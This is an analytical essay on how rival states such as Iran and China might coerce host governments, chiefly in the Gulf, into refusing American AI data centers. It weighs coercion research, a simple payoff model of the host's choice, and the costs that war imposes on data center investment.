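Armenia shows how easily local criticism of a data center can be confused with Russian disinformation about it. Epress.am's *AI Data Center in Hrazdan Proceeds While Environmental Checks Are Bypassed* (2025) raised concerns about the project's power and water use six months before the first Russian fake appeared. It estimated that the first phase would consume 12 to 13 percent of Armenia's electricity. That was probably several times too high, because it assumed a capacity of 100 megawatts and Recorded Future gives 18. But it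 also reported that the company had filed no environmental assessment, and the environment ministry confirmed that none had been filed. The government could expose the Russian network and still require the assessment.

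## Pressing the host compared with striking the site

A rival that wants American computing capacity out of a neighboring country can attack the data centers or try to make the government turn them away. The case for working on the government rests on five premises:

- Pressure costs the rival less than a strike and is less likely to widen a conflict.
- Host governments value the compute less than Washington does.
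- The rival can make its threats believable.
- A host that complies will be safer than one that does not.
- The capacity a host gives up will not simply move somewhere else.

None of these holds everywhere. In the Gulf, the promise of safety is the hardest to defend. Without that promise, even a frightening threat gives a host little reason to comply.

### Cost and escalation

Ghalibaf's post telling Gulf governments to cut off AI companies required almost nothing of him, and Iran could let the demand lapse without announcing a retreat. A missile strike uses up weapons and gives others a reason to respond. After Iran's first attacks on the Gulf, the United States and six Arab governments condemned them in a joint statement, according to The National's *GCC countries condemn heinous Iran attacks and affirm right to respond* (2026). Saudi Arabia later let American forces operate from its territory,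 according to the Stimson Center, an American research institute.

But strikes can be cheap too. IEMed's *The Gulf in the Crossfire* argues that even a damaged Iranian production line could sustain attacks that cost the defender far more than the attacker. And once a war has begun, the rival is already suffering retaliation, so striking a data center as well may provoke little more.

Threats can also take more effort and risk than they seem to. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. When the challenger also mobilized troops or held conspicuous maneuvers, the target complied fully in half the cases. Without such a display, the target complied in only 6 of 48. Challengers that made these displays may have cared more about the outcome, so the displays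 may explain only part of the difference. If a host ignores the threat, the rival must either carry it out and accept all the consequences of a strike, or expect its next threat to cause less fear.

Pressure is therefore clearly less risky for a rival that is at peace with the host and wants to stay that way. China would risk war with the United States by bombing an American data center in Malaysia, but not by restricting Malaysian exports. This advantage was much smaller for Iran by October 2026, because Iran had already attacked every Gulf monarchy.

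### What the compute is worth to each side

The premise that hosts care less than Washington may be backward for the UAE, even though AI is central to American strategy and a Gulf state can live off oil. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* estimates that a 100-megawatt site costs about the same to build and run in the UAE as in the United States. An American company that lost an Emirati site would therefore still have other good locations, while the UAE would lose the industry.

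Phillips-Robins and colleagues list what a government gains from having compute at home. Its armed forces can run sensitive AI systems without depending on a foreign provider that might cut them off in a crisis. It also has something to tax if automation moves income from wages to company profits. G42 said after the first strikes that its "conviction has only deepened," according to The Next Web, though a company with so much invested would almost certainly have said so either way.

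This objection is persuasive for the UAE, but it doesn't settle what a threatened host will do. Unlike the United States, the host also has airports, refineries and cities within range of the rival's missiles. A government could value its data centers more than the United States does and still give them up to protect the rest of the country.

The benefit of hosting could also shrink for reasons unrelated to Iran. Tahir Gok, a data center consultant quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), said foreign firms were waiting to see whether Gulf sites would attract enough customers. A host would find a half-empty data center much easier to give up.

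### The host's choice as a formula

A simple model helps to show how these considerations combine. Suppose a rival demands that a host refuse or expel American compute. The host can keep the compute or comply, and its choice depends on the following quantities:

- B is the yearly benefit of hosting.
- G is what the patron adds if the host keeps the compute, such as easier access to chips.
- P is the penalty the patron imposes if the host gives it up.
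- R is the rival's reward for complying, and r is the chance that the rival pays it.
- D is the damage the rival threatens to do.
- p1 is the chance of suffering that damage after keeping the compute, and p2 is the chance of suffering it after complying.

A host that keeps the compute receives B and G but risks the damage:

B + G − p1D

A host that complies may receive the reward, pays the penalty and still runs some risk:

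rR − P − p2D

It complies if the second amount is larger than the first. Moving the terms for damage to one side and the patron's terms to the other gives:

rR + (p1 − p2)D > B + G + P

The left side is the possible reward and lower risk of attack that the rival can offer. The right side is everything the host would give up. The threatened damage counts only to the extent that complying makes it less likely.

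Suppose, using invented figures in billions of dollars a year, that r = 0.5, R = 1, D = 20, p1 = 0.4, B = 2, G = 1 and P = 3.

| | p2 = 0.3 | p2 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from keeping the compute | −5 | −5 |
| Payoff from complying | −8.5 | −4.5 |
| Left side of the formula | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Right side of the formula | 6 | 6 |
| The host's choice | Keeps the compute | Complies |

The rival makes the same threat in both columns, and the host is equally likely to be attacked if it defies the rival. The host complies only in the second column, because there compliance cuts the risk of attack from 40 percent to 10 percent. The host's choice changes at a p2 of 12.5 percent.

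A rival that could not lower p2 below 0.3 would have to compensate, for instance by threatening more than 55 in damage, nearly three times as much, or by offering a reward of more than 8. Attacking more often would not help if it also made compliant hosts less safe. If p1 rose from 0.4 to 0.6 and p2 from 0.3 to 0.5, the host would be much worse off, but the left side would still be 2.5.

A host is more likely to accept a smaller demand. Suppose it would lose only 1.3 by capping new capacity, counting lost growth, lost American favors and penalties. The first threat, worth 2.5, would then be enough. If offered the same reward, the host would accept a cap that reduced the risk by more than 4 percentage points. This agrees with Crawford's advice to keep demands modest.

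The host may also be able to reduce P by hiding its reasons. If it blamed the power grid and Washington believed it, the right side of the original example would fall from 6 to 3, only slightly more than the rival offers in the first column.

The model leaves a good deal out. Governments have to guess these numbers, and ministers may disagree about them. The chips that Washington would withhold from a disloyal host belong in either G or P, because double counting would exaggerate the patron's influence. The formula also covers only one demand, but a host that gives way once may face another. If the United States punished a host by removing air defenses, p2 would rise, making the rival's promise of safety worth less.

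### How often threats work

After its attacks in 2026, Iran had little trouble convincing Gulf governments that it would attack again, so p1 in the formula was high.

Yet targets often defy believable threats. In Sechser's data, the target complied in full in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41.4 percent. Stronger challengers succeeded less often. Those that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded 36.2 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the rest. States with nuclear weapons succeeded against states without them in only 6 of 33 cases.

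*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a 2025 book by the political scientist Reid Pauly, cites estimates that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts.

These rates are a poor forecast for data centers. Sechser left out threats between countries already fighting each other, which excludes some of Iran's dealings with the Gulf. He also left out demands about policies that had not yet taken effect, so his list could include a demand to close a running data center but not a demand to turn away a planned one. The second would count as deterrence, which most scholars think is easier. His percentages also come from simple comparisons, which don't account for the possibility that powerful states make harder demands than weak ones.

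Sechser also distinguishes what a target concedes from what a challenger takes by force. In 1990 Saddam Hussein rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait, so the threat failed, even though the United States and its allies then drove his army out. By the same reasoning, a rival that destroyed a data center after the host ignored its demand would have removed the compute but failed to coerce the host.

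### Why compliance has to bring safety

One explanation for the poor record of strong states is that their targets expect punishment whatever they do. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this the assurance dilemma. The steps a state takes to make its threats more convincing make its promise of restraint less convincing. Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* summarizes that promise as "if you comply, I will not harm you." Unlike a promise to defend an ally, it has to come from the state making the threat.

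Pauly's book gives three reasons why a target may doubt the promise, and all of them apply to Gulf hosts. First, the rival may have other demands. Iran objects to American bases as well as to AI companies. Second, other attackers may ignore the bargain. Saudi Arabia would still have to worry about the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, who greatly increased their attacks on it in 2026. Third, a concession may reveal something that invites a new threat. A host that closed a site over its military work would confirm that such work had taken place there.

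Pauly's cases come from efforts to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons. In the 1980s South Africa's leaders saw little point in giving up their nuclear program, because they expected economic sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. Iraq destroyed its program after the 1991 Gulf War but never fully disclosed what it had done. By the end of the 1990s its leaders had decided that no amount of cooperation would get the sanctions lifted. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors," and he chose to do without the inspectors.

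Libya gave up its program in 2003, after the United States and Britain had worked hard to reassure Muammar Qaddafi. They kept out officials who might have spoiled the deal and showed Libya what they already knew, so that it could confess without giving them new grounds for punishment. Eight years later, American and British aircraft helped overthrow him. Gulf governments know this history, which shows that assurances can work but that a target may be unwise to rely on them.

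*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, argues that successful coercion needs both believable threats and believable assurances. But in one of his own cases, Iran cut back its nuclear weapons program in 2003 out of fear of an American attack, even though Washington had made no effort to assure it. Iran complied only partly, moving some of the work underground and into activities it could more easily deny. A threatened AI host might likewise delay one project and keep the rest.

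*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* gives more direct evidence from an experiment. In 2018 Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. They randomly varied whether China or the United States was stronger in the region. They also varied whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or had gone back to demand more.

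Respondents then judged how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused (p1) and if it gave in (p2). They rated a stronger China about 0.45 points more likely, on a five-point scale, to carry out its threat, but also about 0.2 points less likely to show restraint if the United States gave in. Respondents who read that China had kept its word to Vietnam found its promise of restraint about 0.35 points more believable, with no clear change in how believable they found its threat. They were also about 13 percent less willing to resist.

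Greater power still helped China on balance, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. Cebul and his coauthors note that most respondents began with only moderate belief in the threat. If a target is already convinced, more power may add little to the threat while still damaging the promise. The Gulf hosts were probably already convinced by the autumn of 2026, though findings from an online survey of Americans may not apply to a cabinet whose airports have been bombed.

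Assurances have a smaller role in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, which finds that threats are useful in many crises, while assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. A rival may not need to promise a compliant host anything if punishing it further would only waste the rival's resources. China came close to this position when it ended its campaign over THAAD after a few sentences from a South Korean minister. Iran had other reasons to keep attacking Gulf states, so it had a greater need to make a convincing promise.

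### The airspace promises of January 2026

Gulf governments had recently tried to avoid Iranian attacks by making a concession. In January, as Washington threatened to attack Iran, Tehran warned that it would strike American military and shipping assets in return. Saudi Arabia told Iran that it would not let anyone use its land or airspace for an attack, according to Business Recorder's *Saudi Arabia tells Iran its land, airspace won’t be used in strike* (2026). By the end of the month the UAE had also ruled out the use of its airspace, as DW's *US-Iran tensions* (2026) reported.

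Iran attacked both countries anyway when the war began. Khaleej Times' *Iranian attacks on Gulf states* (2026) stresses that the attacks came despite these explicit assurances and hit civilian and residential buildings. Iran also struck Oman, which, according to IEMed, had been working for a peaceful settlement only weeks earlier. Saudi Arabia then reversed its policy on American forces.

Tehran could reply that the Gulf states had not done enough, because they still hosted the bases. It had also addressed its January threat mainly to Washington and had not clearly offered to spare those states. The episode is therefore an imperfect test of whether Iran keeps its promises. But a host deciding how to answer Ghalibaf would remember that it had restricted American forces once before and Iran had fired missiles at it anyway.

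Iranian officials have tried to sound more reassuring. On October 19, the day after Ghalibaf's post, a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards said Iran was ready to sign security agreements with Arab states. Vedomosti reported this alongside Rezaei's warning of strikes on seven Gulf countries if the war resumed. An agreement that protected hosts even if the war resumed might reduce p2 considerably, but Iran has not publicly offered one.

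### Hosts with American bases

The bases would be a further difficulty even if Iran were sincere, because a host with an American base is a target whether or not it has American data centers. The difference between p1 and p2 is only the extra danger that the compute brings. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the bases and other quarrels give a host a 38 percent chance of attack and the compute adds 2 points. The left side of the formula in the earlier example would then be only 0.9, too little to get the host to accept even the cap that cost it 1.3.

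Iran could make data centers the main source of danger by sparing everything else, but it would then have to give up attacks on oil facilities and bases, which probably do more to influence Washington. Pressure should work better against a host that has no American bases and few other disputes with the rival, because the compute might account for most of that host's risk.

A host may also find a way to become safer while giving up less. The UAE apparently did so in 2026 by restoring flights and trade with Iran. If diplomacy of this kind lowered p1 from 0.4 to 0.2, and the host expected a p2 of 0.1 after complying, the left side would fall from 6.5 to 2.5 and the host would no longer gain enough from giving up its compute. A rival that rewards small gestures therefore gives the host less reason to meet its larger demand.

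### Companies may leave even if the host stays

The assurance dilemma hardly applies to data center companies because, unlike countries, they can move out of range. A host that complies must trust the rival not to attack anyway, but a company that builds in Texas instead has nothing left in the Gulf for Iran to hit.

Higher costs could drive companies away before any missile hits. A July article in Just Security estimated this effect using the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, two of whom helped write the article. The estimate assumes that war delays a data center in the UAE by six months, raises construction costs, excluding computing equipment, by 10 percent, and adds a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the capital cost. Under these assumptions, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States.

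In the original model, the UAE had an advantage of about 3.5 percent over the United States before the war. A short war with the costs just described would leave it about 1.7 percent behind. A longer war, with a year's delay, a 20 percent rise in construction costs and a premium of 1 percent, would leave it 7.8 percent behind and sixth of the ten countries in the model.

These differences are small enough for other factors to outweigh them. In the same model, a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a data center's value. A Gulf government that guaranteed customers, or itself paid slightly more for computing, could roughly offset the effect of even the longer war. The researchers warn that good data on the war's effects are scarce.

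The estimate probably treats insurance too simply. Hoffman (2026) reports in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* that by April the price of $100 million of war cover had risen from $250,000 to $5 million a year. The most cover a developer could buy for one property had fallen from $3 billion to about $100 million. By Epoch AI's cost model, a 100-megawatt site costs about $3.8 billion, so a premium of 0.5 percent would be $19 million a year. At April's prices, a developer would have paid only $5 million but insured less than 3 percent of the site. The risk that no insurer would take mattered more than the premium, because lenders might charge more to accept it or refuse to lend.

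Companies' actions so far have been less dramatic. EnterpriseAM reported in October that work was continuing on more than $100 billion of Gulf projects without broad stoppages. Microsoft had announced plans in September to invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, though only $2 billion of that was new. But Gok said several international developers' boards had become more cautious about committing more money, though he did not think the war was necessarily the main reason. Companies seem more likely to pass up new projects than to abandon current ones.

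If that caution lasts, a rival could get something like a cap without any host's agreement. But the host might also draw closer to Washington by asking it to guarantee the companies' investments.

### Whether the capacity would move

Similar costs in the two countries suggest that much of the capacity would eventually go elsewhere. In March, investors and analysts expected Europe to gain customers and the UAE to look abroad for sites, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). The Abu Dhabi fund MGX had already increased its investment in a data center near Paris built around the French AI company Mistral, according to Just Security.

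A displaced project has to start again in a queue for power. Companies can shorten the wait by generating electricity on site, but GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, says it has sold out through 2028. The rival would therefore gain a delay, perhaps of a year or more, but would lose most of the benefit once the replacement opened. Because most advanced AI compute is in the United States, losing one foreign host would probably slow American AI only slightly.

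Striking the site has an advantage over pressing the host, because the owner can't move destroyed chips to another country. But a rival that only wants the compute out of its region would not mind if it reopened somewhere like Norway.

### The rival's own payoffs

A rival's payoff from pressing the host is roughly qV − c, where q is the chance that the host complies, V is what the rival gains if it does, and c is what the rival loses by making the threat, including embarrassment if the host ignores it. The payoff from striking the site is W − k, where W is the expected value of the capacity destroyed and k is what the rival loses through weapons used, retaliation and reduced goodwill.

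V can be much larger than W in the Gulf, where most of the planned capacity does not yet exist. One government decision could stop several gigawatts, while a missile can destroy only what is already built. Striking an unfinished site does especially little damage because most of the chips have yet to arrive. Dispersal widens the gap, since the rival would have to hit many buildings to achieve what one ministry could do by refusing permits. But V hardly matters if q is close to zero, as it may be, and a strike does not need the host's consent.

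A rival can also strike one site to frighten the host into refusing others. Its payoff is then W + q′V − k − c, where q′ is the chance that the host complies after the strike. Striking is better than pressing alone if W + (q′ − q)V is greater than k. A strike that makes compliance more likely can be worthwhile even if it destroys little. If it makes compliance less likely, only the value of the destruction can justify it.

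A strike can make a host more likely to comply because it shows that the rival will act on its threats and leaves the host with less to lose by complying. Bahrain would give up less by refusing to let Amazon rebuild than it would have by closing a working data center in February. Sechser's finding that displays of force are associated with success supports the first effect, but it covers mobilizations and maneuvers and does not show that hitting the target works better.

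The same strike can lower the chance of compliance by making the host doubt that it will ever be left alone. It may also change how much the host values its patron. Four days after the war began, Hamzawy (2026) argued in *Iran Is Pushing Its Neighbors Toward the United States* that the attacks were driving Gulf states closer to Washington. By mid-April, Guzansky and Tira (2026) wrote in *The War with Iran from the Perspective of the Gulf States* that the war had exposed the limits of American protection and that the Gulf states would probably keep hedging between the powers. *Why the Gulf states won't side with America*, published in Engelsberg Ideas a few months later, made the same prediction.

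The later judgments rest on more experience of how the United States fought the war. NESA Center's *Calculated Restraint Gulf Strategy in the Iran Conflict* (2026) explains that Gulf governments expect American defenses to protect American forces first, Israel second and the Gulf states last. That expectation reduces G, which helps the rival. But a host then also expects attacks to get through whatever it decides about data centers, and under the formula an equal rise in p1 and p2 gives the host no new reason to comply.

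Rewards carry a different risk, because a host may take the money and stay with its patron. A rival would therefore prefer to pay after the host acts, while the host would prefer to be paid first. If the rival insists on waiting, the host will assume a lower r and discount the offer. Yang points out in *Major Power Rivalry and Wedge Strategy of Concessions* that a rival may only want to delay a host's reconciliation with its patron after a quarrel, which would take a much smaller reward than getting the host to expel a data center.

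For China, pressing the host is the only one of these options that makes sense short of war with the United States. Iran has tried all three, and they interfere with one another. To make its October demand work, Iran would have to stop attacking hosts that complied, even if Washington resumed the war. That would be hard because Tehran wants to keep the option of punishing the Gulf states for what the United States does, as Rezaei's threats show.
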